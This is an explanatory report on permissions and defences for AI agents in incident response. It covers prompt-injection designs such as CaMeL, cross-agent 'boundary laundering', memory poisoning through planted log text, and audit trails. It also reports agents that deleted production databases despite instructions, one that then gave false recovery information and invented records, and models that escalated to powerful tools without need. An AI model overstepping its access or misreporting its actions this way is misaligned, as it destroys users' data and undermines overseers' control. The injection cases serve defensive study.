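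1. The planner reads the alert and the team's instructions, and writes the program. The alert must not contain customers' text, because the planner trusts it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the log query. It tags the result with its source and with who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the logs and returns a time and the name of a step. The interpreter stores the answer in `finding` without showing it to the planner, and gives it the same tags because it came from the logs.
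4. The quarantined model picks a commit in the same way.
5. Before posting the report, the interpreter checks the tags against the team's policy for that tool. Staff may read the logs, so the report goes out. If the program had tried to send `finding` to a search engine, the interpreter would have refused.

If a customer writes that the shop must install a certain package to stop the errors, the quarantined model may treat this as true. But the program has no step that installs anything, so the customer's text can't cause an installation.

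The tags address a weakness in an earlier design that had only the two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a request to send Bob a document at the address in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can redirect the document by changing the address, without adding a step. CaMeL can detect that the address came from an untrusted file and ask the user before sending.

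The fixed program and the tags don't ensure that the diagnosis is correct. An attacker may still get the quarantined model to name the wrong commit, which the engineer will then see in the report. If the program contains an "if" statement, planted text may also determine which branch runs, but only among the branches the planner wrote.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

CaMeL protects a single agent, but the protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team in which a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent each ran CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the team to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The coordinator's planner never saw the planted instruction, but its program inserted the summary into the message for the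 notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another. Whenever an agent can read untrusted data and pass the result to another agent in a message, some ordinary request will make the second agent's instructions depend on that data, so the problem doesn't depend on a mistake in one particular program.

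Protecting each agent separately still helps. When Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the OMNI-LEAK attack on agents running CaMeL, it failed in all five trials. The attack had to make the database agent add a query to its own plan, which CaMeL prevented.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every message in two. In the shop, the coordinator's call to the code agent would look like this:

```python
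code_agent(
    message="Fix the fault described in the variables and add a test.",
    variables={"finding": finding, "commit": suspect},
)
```

The code agent's planner can read only `message`, and the interpreter rejects the call if any part of `message` came from a tool's output. The values in `variables` keep their tags, and a quarantined model can use those values to draft the fix. The draft is still untrusted, so the engineer has to review it as carefully as before.

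On a benchmark with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against the older models. Without it, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might succeed more often.

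The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking every value correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into a longer text, which is how most programs build messages. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits some of the gaps in CaMeL's tracking.

### How much work still gets done

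AssetOpsBench, the test closest to incident response, has a coordinator and four specialist agents answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Splitting the messages lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest models.

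These runs had no policies on what data each tool may receive, and such policies can reduce the number of tasks completed. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 with them. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports another independent rerun, covering banking, travel and office tasks, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The models and setups differ too much to combine these results into one figure.

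Most failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation when the right sequence of actions is contained in untrusted data. Incident diagnosis often has this problem because each log query depends on what the last one found. A program may also receive the wrong data and continue without detecting the error. In several runs, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested period returned data for a nearby one, and its parent continued. In the shop, the telemetry agent might return logs from before the 14:00 release, and the coordinator would then compare the wrong hour.

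A person can restore some of the lost flexibility. After the first program posts its report, the engineer could confirm the suspected commit, and the planner could then write a second program that treats that commit as a trusted fact. Garby and colleagues build a similar step, called endorsement, into their agent. Before the agent's program reads a piece of outside data, it must declare that it will trust that data. With one model, endorsement raised the number of completed runs from 30 to 36 of 48.

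Attacks on this agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on a task in which the user had told it to read a file and make the payment described there. Tracking where data came from can't separate a genuine payment request from a false one in the same file. The shop would have the same problem if it told its code agent to apply whatever fix an old incident record recommends.

A program that breaks a policy may fail only at its last step, after several minutes of the incident have passed. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the whole program before running any of it. In one example, a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the program can reach the disconnection without an approval step, the checker returns the sequence of steps that breaks the rule, and the planner tries again. The method may reject some safe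 programs because it considers sequences that could never happen.

### Memory as a message to future agents

An incident record is also a message, though its reader may be an agent that starts work months later. The shop's search agent found one useful record, about a similar leak in another service. Three published systems create such records automatically.

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a file named `lessons.md` that lists every resolved incident with its root cause, its fix and anything worth remembering. The on-call agent adds entries without being asked, and every new investigation starts with reading the file. When a pattern recurs often enough, the team moves it into the investigation instructions. One entry is a warning against guessing from a configuration file before looking at the metrics, written after an engineer made that mistake.

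OpenAI's sample bot has a tool called `recall_incidents` that searches a file of past incidents. When an alert resolves, the application saves the first 1,200 characters of the agent's analysis as `root_cause`. The entry has no field to record whether anyone confirmed the cause. An alert can stop for reasons unrelated to the analysis, so the application may store a wrong guess as an established cause.

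Azure SRE Agent writes a "session insight" after every conversation or automatic task. According to Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge*, the insight records the symptoms, the steps that worked, the root cause and the pitfalls in searchable form. Microsoft says the stored root cause helps the agent find likely causes faster in later incidents. It also says the agent discards the raw query results behind an insight when the conversation ends or the agent condenses its context. A later reader therefore has to check the insight against the monitoring system's logs, if they still exist.

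Suppose an attacker floods the shop with faulty requests and, in their text, blames the database driver and recommends an older, vulnerable version. The telemetry agent believes the text and reports it. The engineer ignores the advice and restarts the servers, the attacker stops, and the alert resolves. If the shop saves its records as OpenAI's sample does, they now list "faulty database driver" as the root cause and may include the advice to go back to the older version.

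Two months later, a real leak causes similar errors. The search agent finds the record, and the coordinator reads it as the company's own experience because nothing in it shows that a stranger wrote the explanation. If the new investigation reaches the same conclusion, the company will have two records that seem to support each other. Unless the person promoting it checks the evidence, a team that promotes repeated patterns could then turn the false cause into a standing instruction, with no action from the attacker after the first day.

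*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites experiments in which parts of this chain occurred. A web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the instructions on it to memory and later recalled them on other websites. In another study, 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped the limits that its source had placed on its use.

### Keeping a false record from spreading

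The shop should first separate permission to write records from permission to read them. The coordinator can keep writing to the current incident's document, but only the engineer should be able to add entries to the archive that the search agent reads, so that no agent can plant a record there directly. The engineer already has to write a postmortem, so approving the archive entry adds little work. For small incidents without a postmortem, the archive could store the symptoms and leave the cause blank.

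Reviewers need to check the reported cause against the evidence, because a well-organized report can still be wrong. Microsoft's *Review agent insights in Azure SRE Agent* describes a timeline and an evaluation that people can read after each investigation. The insights also include a score from 1 to 5, which Microsoft says rates completeness, so a thorough report of the wrong cause could score well.

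Labels of origin help when nobody has time for a full review. A label could show that the cause given in an entry came from log text written by customers and that no person has confirmed it. In the study of 49 combinations, storing such a label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that had followed from the missing limits. The program that calls the tools should attach the source, because an attacker can write a false label into the text itself. In one test, a single planted line defeated a simple origin check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Linking each tool result to the call that produced it fixed this.

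Old memory entries can mislead agents even if they were true when written. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which, after earlier facts had reversed, agents that only added to their memory did worse than agents with no memory. Withdrawing contradicted entries preserved accuracy. The shop could tie each entry to a version of the service and ask for a fresh check once that version is no longer in use. Deleting all entries after six months would be simpler, but it would also remove records of rare faults.

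### What a signature proves

A signature can show that a message came from someone who holds a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. If the coordinator signs its tasks, the code agent's program can reject a log line that looks like a task from the coordinator. It can also reject a task from a compromised telemetry agent, as long as that agent can't use the coordinator's key.

A signature doesn't show that a message is true or that its sender is still trustworthy, as Safin and colleagues demonstrated in a test with a stolen signing key.

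When somebody presses the approval button in Slack, OpenAI's sample bot uses Slack's signature only to confirm that Slack sent the request. It then separately checks whether that person may approve the rollback. Alerts from outside services need a similar signature check, and even a genuine alert may quote text that a customer typed.

An old message with a valid signature can also do harm if the receiver accepts it twice. Single-use tokens don't fully solve this for agents. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes systems that issue a new token whenever an agent retries a task or resumes after a crash, so one approval can lead to several executions. Suppose the engineer approves one restart and the agent crashes before recording the result. When it resumes, it may restart the servers again while customers are paying. To prevent this, the service that issues the tokens has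 to count the actions taken under each approval and keep that count outside the agent's conversation.

### Auditing what crosses

An ordinary log of tool calls might show that the code agent opened a pull request, but not that the idea came from a discount code two months earlier. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes recording every point at which information moves, such as when an agent reads something, writes to memory, condenses its history, hands work to a peer, acts, or returns to an earlier state. Each record identifies what went in, what came out, where it came from and who authorised it. It also contains a fingerprint of the previous record, so later changes and deletions are detectable.

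With these records, an investigator could trace a harmful pull request back through the coordinator's task and the old incident entry to the original log line. The records can also reveal lost information, such as an engineer's instruction not to touch the payment servers, which may disappear when the coordinator summarizes a long conversation. In one cited test, summarization methods kept only 17% of users' constraints on average, while saving the constraints separately preserved most of them. A model can then check whether the summary still contains each saved constraint, and a fixed rule can block or repair the summary if any is missing.

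The researchers tested their system on 240 multi-step runs, half of which contained a planted fault such as a forged source, a reused approval or a lost constraint. Using the full records, they detected 98.3% of the faults with no false alarms, and identified the step that caused the fault equally often. Using only a log of tool calls, they detected 16.7%. Without the links between pieces of information, they could identify the responsible step in only 48.3% of cases. Basic recording took a median of less than 0.1 milliseconds per step, and each record averaged 524 bytes.

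The near-perfect result calls for some caution because the team that designed the records also chose the faults and has not yet tested the system broadly on live agents. The records also can't show whether a diagnosis is true, and they are only as reliable as the program that writes them.

Labelling is difficult in incident work because much of the evidence comes from logs that outsiders can influence. If a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one customer's discount code makes the whole report untrusted, and the label stops being useful. The researchers suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately or tracking the source of each claim. In the shop's report, the 14:00 release time, which came from the deployment system, would then stay marked as trusted, while the explanation taken from a log message would stay marked as an outsider's text.

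## What narrow permissions cost, and what broad ones have cost

When the shop withholds a permission from an agent, a person has to do that part of the work, and the repair may take longer. How much longer depends on the stage. The table continues the checkout example with invented times.

| Stage | Checkout incident | What restricted agents do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 14:05–14:10 | Suggest better alert rules beforehand | Decide which alerts ring a phone |
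| Diagnosis | 14:10–14:24 | Query telemetry, search for recent changes | Check the finding |
| Proposal | 14:24–14:35 | Write and test the fix, open the pull request | Usually nothing |
| Approval | 14:35–14:40 | Supply evidence and an automated review | Read the change and decide |
| Execution | 14:40–14:50 | Watch whether the errors stop | Merge and deploy |

The repair takes 45 minutes, including 25 for the agents' main work. Doubling the agents' speed would save the shop about 12 minutes, and removing the approval step would save five. At three in the morning, though, approval might take 25 minutes because an engineer would have to wake up, read the code and find a colleague, and it would then be the longest stage.

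Customers care more about when they can pay than about when the bug is fixed. Suppose the engineer restarts the servers at 14:15, and each restart keeps the checkout running for about fifteen minutes. Customers lose the first ten minutes, but further restarts prevent most of the remaining harm. If the shop has promised 99.99% availability, those ten minutes use up most of the 13 minutes of downtime allowed per quarter. An agent with permission to restart the servers at 14:10 would have halved the loss. Instant approval of the code fix at 14:35 would have helped customers very little. Slow approval does the most harm when there is no stopgap, because every minute of waiting then adds a minute of outage.

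Keeping a person in incident response doesn't have to make it slow. At Salesforce, which sells business software, engineers woken at night used to piece together evidence from 10 to 15 tools. Agents now collect the evidence, suggest causes and prepare repairs that people start with one click. Donoghue, who leads the incident team, reports in *How Agentforce Empowered Incident Response Automation to Cut Common Resolution Time* that response time for the company's most common major incidents fell by 70–80%. Donoghue credits automating decisions about which customers to help first, along with thousands of jobs that people used to start by hand. The article doesn't give the number of incidents or a comparison group.

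### Anthropic's on-call agent

Anthropic's on-call agent handles failures in continuous integration, the automated building and testing of code changes. An administrator gave it its own service account and access to monitoring tools such as Datadog and Grafana.

Fixed rules raise the alerts. Claude reads each alert and uses written criteria to decide whether to wake the engineer or wait until morning. It also studies the first few days of data from a new service and suggests changes to the rules. This saves people tedious work, but a false all-clear is more dangerous here than in the shop, where the 5% rule rings the phone directly.

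For diagnosis, a coordinating agent starts a subagent for each source: Grafana, the log store, the paging service, GitHub, the incident chat channels and Kubernetes, the software that runs services across many machines. The coordinator combines their findings into a situation report. Anthropic says the first analysis appears a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and that the fastest reports include the root cause within four minutes.

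Most fixes arrive as pull requests, which the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys. For some other problems, such as a surge in demand, Claude writes instructions for a person to carry out. Once, a colleague reported at 10pm that about 44 tests weren't running. Claude found that somebody had turned on a feature flag that morning. (A feature flag is a switch that turns part of a program on or off without a new release.) The colleague turned the flag off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. The on-call engineer writes that such a report used to take an hour of work.

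A separate agent handles gradual deployment. It runs in Claude Code with the engineer's own permissions, sends a small share of traffic to the new version, watches for problems and adjusts the feature flag up or down. The task is fairly safe because a flag change is easy to reverse, but the agent's credential presumably also allows it to do anything else the engineer may do. Anthropic doesn't describe any narrower limit on this agent, or separate credentials for the subagents that investigate.

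All these figures come from the company that sells the product, and it reports no comparison group, so we can't tell how quickly the same engineers would have worked without the agent. The 14 minutes is the time until an analysis appears, whether or not it is correct, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude doesn't always get it right the first time. A build failure mostly delays colleagues, so waiting for a person does less harm to Anthropic's team than it would to a shop that can't take payments.

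### Permissions too narrow to see the cause

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a book-length review from August 2026, warns against permissions that are too narrow, which left agents reasoning from an incomplete view, and permissions that are too broad, which let small mistakes have large consequences. Both claims are plausible, but the evidence is thin. They come from a post on the Reddit forum r/LLMDevs, dated 8 January 2026, in which one user summarised a year of deploying agents inside a company. Jarmak describes the post as one person's report, which can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

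Jarmak proposes deciding on read and write access separately. An agent investigating a failed release should be able to see the deployment settings, the running version, the logs and the health checks, but not start a deployment. This would help in the case raised at the beginning, where the fault is in a network device whose logs the telemetry agent can't read. The shop could give the agent those logs without giving it any control over the device. A compromised agent could then disclose more, so the shop would still want to leave out sources full of customer data.

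More access doesn't always produce a better diagnosis, though. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave agents different sets of tools for finding the root causes of 375 failures. All the tools worked on the same data. One set only fetched measurements, another analysed them, and a third suggested a diagnosis. For comparison, some agents had no ready-made tools and wrote their own analysis in Python.

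With the strongest model tested, Qwen3.7-Plus, the agents that wrote their own code named the right service first in 85.4% of cases. Those with only the diagnostic tools did so in 82.8% of cases and took less than half the time. Adding more tools sometimes helped agents identify the type of failure but made them worse at locating it. In some runs, the agent received a correct suggestion but rejected it after looking at further evidence. Limiting agents to a few tools may therefore reduce their accuracy very little. The result is weaker evidence about limiting the data they can see, because the researchers didn't restrict that.

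*DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark of agents that repair faulty data processing, tested restricted access to data on ten cases. The agent was not given the build log or the change history, but was still told exactly which test had failed. GPT-5's first guess at the cause was right 42% of the time, compared with 43% when it had the log, and it repaired slightly more cases without the log. Accuracy fell sharply in a separate test that also replaced the exact symptom with a vague one.

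Ten cases are too few to settle much, but the result supports the shop's decision to keep telemetry from the code agent and send it a precise finding instead. The agents in the same test also rarely opened the incident reports available to them, so a team can take on the extra risk of broad access and get no benefit from it.

Teams could learn more about their own systems by measuring the problems that refusals cause. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and recommends measuring false denials, delay and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. The shop could record every query that its monitoring system refuses and ask in the postmortem whether the answer would have helped. If the same refusal delays three investigations, the permission is probably too narrow.

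### What current agents can diagnose and repair

Denying an agent permission to make repairs loses little if its repairs would have failed anyway. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 failures in live systems and let them run commands that changed those systems. Depending on the agent and model, they diagnosed 38.1% to 72.6% of failures correctly and fixed 40.4% to 78.5%. They ran 19 to 28 read commands on average before their first change, which suggests that a read-only agent could do a large part of the job.

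Agents that misdiagnosed a failure still fixed it in 22% to 62% of cases, either by applying a familiar remedy or by trying again when the first attempt didn't help. This is an argument for letting an agent act, since a read-only agent can't learn from a failed repair. But success rates fell sharply on the benchmark's new kinds of failure, such as disk errors and overloads that sustain themselves. Claude Code both diagnosed the failure correctly and repaired it 60.8% of the time on problems taken from older benchmarks, and 28.2% of the time on the new kinds.

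Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) set a much harder test in *SRE-Marathon*. Over an hour, they introduced about sixty faults into a running application, each lasting four to twelve minutes and often overlapping with others. Every two minutes, the agent could read the alerts and then restart services, go back to an earlier version or change the code.

The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Methods that reliably noticed faults did so within about three minutes, but no method repaired more than 2.4% of faults while they were still active. In one run, Claude Code identified the affected service, tried two settings that didn't help and submitted a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It then chose the right remedy, reverting to the earlier version, but only two minutes before the fault was due to end, too late for the repair to take effect.

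Missing permissions can't explain most of these failures, because every method had tools for making repairs. With the model Kimi K2.5, four methods left users with more errors and delays than if nobody had intervened, about 50% more in the worst case. The same four methods reduced the harm when they used GPT-5.6 Luna. The scores probably understate what a well-funded team could achieve, because the researchers deliberately overloaded the agents and spent less than $8 on models per run, and much stronger models are now available.

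A correct diagnosis may also leave work for the person who approves the repair. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the best model identified the root cause in 78% of cases on one application and 68% on another. But GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting enough evidence to confirm it in about 33% of cases on the first application and 29% on the second. An engineer who receives such a report has to finish the investigation or approve the repair without confirming the cause.

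### One agent or several

Dividing the work among agents has drawbacks even without restricted permissions. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a coordinated team at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment. Both used GPT-5.4 and had the same test records and device logs. In the team, separate subagents fetched the test records, identified the devices, read the logs and wrote the report.

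Six employees judged reports on two real failures. They preferred the single agent's report for one failure and the team's for the other, and mostly couldn't tell which system had written which report. Over 120 runs, the single agent took about 40 seconds per report, while the team took about 130 seconds and cost roughly twice as much. Two failures are too few to show that teams never produce better reports. The team's extra minute and a half is short compared with the time an engineer needs to review a fix.

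SREGym offers a less controlled comparison between Stratus, a team of agents built for operations work, and Claude Code, a general coding agent, both using Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are their results without unrelated background disturbances.

| | Stratus | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 61.5% | 72.6% |
| Successful repair | 78.5% | 75.6% |
| Both | 54.8% | 60.7% |
| Mean time to diagnosis | 114 seconds | 293 seconds |
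| Mean time to repair | 771 seconds | 702 seconds |
| Tokens per problem | 812,000 | 1.47 million |

Here the team reached a diagnosis sooner and used fewer tokens, but its diagnosis was wrong more often. Clark and colleagues attribute the low token use to software that filters telemetry before the model reads it. They attribute the high repair rate to a mechanism that undoes a failed repair and tries again, though neither feature requires several agents.

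*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) argues for teams of agents, but each of its "agents" is a single call to a model. The experiment compares one long prompt with three short ones that ask in turn for a diagnosis, a repair plan and a risk assessment. The results may support asking a model one question at a time, but the experiment doesn't test agents with different tools or permissions.

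None of these studies compared the same team under narrow permissions and under full access, so the number of minutes that separate permissions add to a repair can still only be estimated, as at the start of this section.

### Damage by agents with write access

The damage from broad permissions is better documented. None of the following cases involved an attacker or a team with separate permissions like the shop's.

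In July 2025, a coding assistant made by Replit deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. *We Deployed AI Agents to Production* (Torres, 2026) reports that the deletion removed data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent had been told in capital letters not to make changes, but it still had permission to make them. When questioned, it replied that it had panicked after its queries returned nothing. It also gave false information about recovery and invented about 4,000 user records. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but a database account without write permission would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent's reasons were.

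In the second case, Amazon's coding tool Kiro deleted and recreated an environment in December 2025. Reuters relayed a *Financial Times* report that this caused a 13-hour interruption to a system used by customers. The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, quotes employees who said that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would.

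Amazon disputes the emphasis and blames a misconfigured role. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. According to The Decoder, the company also said Kiro asks for authorisation by default and the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

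That is a fair point, and also a good reason to give an agent its own, narrower role instead of its operator's. A role without the right to delete the environment would have prevented the damage no matter who or what made the decision. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which might also have prevented the deletion if the reviewer had seen and understood the exact command.

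At PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, a token's scope failed to stop an AI agent from deleting production data. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the incident to 24 April 2026. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to the founder, Jer Crane, it ran into a credential problem and decided to solve it by deleting a storage volume. It found a token in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but Railway, which hosted the system, also accepted it for deleting production data. The deletion also removed the backups, which were on the same volume.

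Jarmak, apparently describing the same event, writes that the backups couldn't be recovered. The AI Incident Database records that Railway later helped recover the data and improved its safeguards. Any one of three restrictions could have prevented the loss: a token valid only for domains, a sandbox without production tokens in its files, or a network rule that blocked the agent from the production service. Backups under a separate credential would have made the deletion much less serious.

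The agent in this case gained the power to delete by reading, so an agent that is only meant to read could do the same. The shop's search agent can open every repository, so it is the most likely to come across a forgotten token. Scanning the repositories for secrets is therefore part of keeping it read-only.

### Temporary elevation

A team can keep an agent's ordinary permissions narrow and extend them when an incident requires it. In Jarmak's version, the agent requests one named action on one target. A request to roll back a release would name the service, the version and the expected effect. A person or a separate policy program approves the request, and the credential expires after the call. AWS DevOps Agent's temporary credentials, described earlier, work in much the same way.

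The team has to test that the ordinary credential does not allow the change, and that the temporary one allows it without also allowing related destructive actions. Some services offer only coarse permissions, so the team needs to put either a small program of its own or a person between the agent and the service.

Conditional access seems to work better than removing permissions. *SkillScope* (2026) examined "skills", packages of instructions and code that agents load for particular jobs. Its restrictions cut the number of actions beyond what the task needed, from 279 to 31. Deleting those actions from the skills substantially harmed legitimate work, so the researchers left them available for tasks that required and authorised them.

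But an agent's request for more access isn't good evidence that it needs more. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with three modest tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. They then made the modest tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error, to see whether the model would try another modest tool or switch to a powerful one.

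Six of the models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so right away in five tasks, in 13 after one modest tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. Infrastructure tasks were among the worst for many models, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did best overall, used a powerful tool unnecessarily in 7.1% of them. Instructions to prefer modest tools helped only a little once tools began to fail.

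Connection errors are common during an outage, so an incident agent will often face the situation that leads models to overreach. The program that handles requests should check whether the narrower option is unavailable. Extra read access is the easiest kind to grant quickly. For example, the engineer could give the telemetry agent an hour of access to the network logs after a quick look at the request. Extra write access needs the same careful approval as any other change, and that approval will take just as long during an incident at night.

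### Reversible actions approved in advance

To save time overnight, the team has to decide before an incident which actions software can carry out without waiting. Their effects should be limited and easy to undo. Restarting the checkout servers is a good candidate. The shop could allow restarts of one server at a time, no more than twice an hour, through a program that holds the credential and offers no other action. An attacker who misled the agent could then cause a brief interruption but couldn't keep the shop offline with endless restarts.

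Rolling back to the previous version would have been a mistake here because the orders table had changed, even though it looks like an equally good candidate. Whether an action is reversible depends on the state of the system, so the program has to check that state each time. In the shop, it could refuse to roll back any release that has changed the database.

Advance approval also lets an engineer think through the conditions for a restart on a quiet afternoon, with colleagues available, instead of deciding half asleep. But the engineer approves the restart without seeing the particular case. If the servers are failing because of an attack, a restart may destroy evidence that the investigators need.

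### The case for full autonomy

Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, argues that people can't repair the largest networks fast enough, because failures can spread within seconds and human repairs take minutes to hours. Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure networking group, describes a system of four agents that receive an incident, plan a repair, carry it out and verify the result. The system acts without human approval in categories of incident where it has earned enough trust.

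The system starts by giving advice and gains authority one category at a time, based on its success rate, unnecessary actions, rollbacks and how often people overrule it. It loses that authority automatically if failures increase. Before each action, it estimates which services a mistake would affect and passes the decision to a person if the estimated impact exceeds a limit. It also saves the configuration before a repair and restores it if the repair doesn't work.

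Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood failures without human help and has cut repair times from hours to minutes. It acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, with no visible effect on customers. These are the developer's own figures, published without the number of incidents or a detailed baseline. Even if they are somewhat inflated, a team that insisted on approving every repair of a well-understood failure would prolong outages for little gain in safety.

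The gap between more than 90% and SRE-Marathon's 2.4% has a lot to do with the kind of work. Malik counts familiar failures for which the company has tested procedures, while Tian and colleagues' agents faced a stream of overlapping and often unfamiliar ones. The two best methods in their test relied most on fixed rules, and one used no language model. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* similarly finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much weaker evidence for agents that change live systems.

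The case for letting an agent act without approval is therefore strongest when the failure is familiar, the repair is reversible and waiting does immediate harm. The shop's restart meets all three conditions, but the code fix meets none, because the bug is new, a bad change to payments could corrupt orders before anyone notices, and restarts can keep the checkout open while the engineer reads the pull request.
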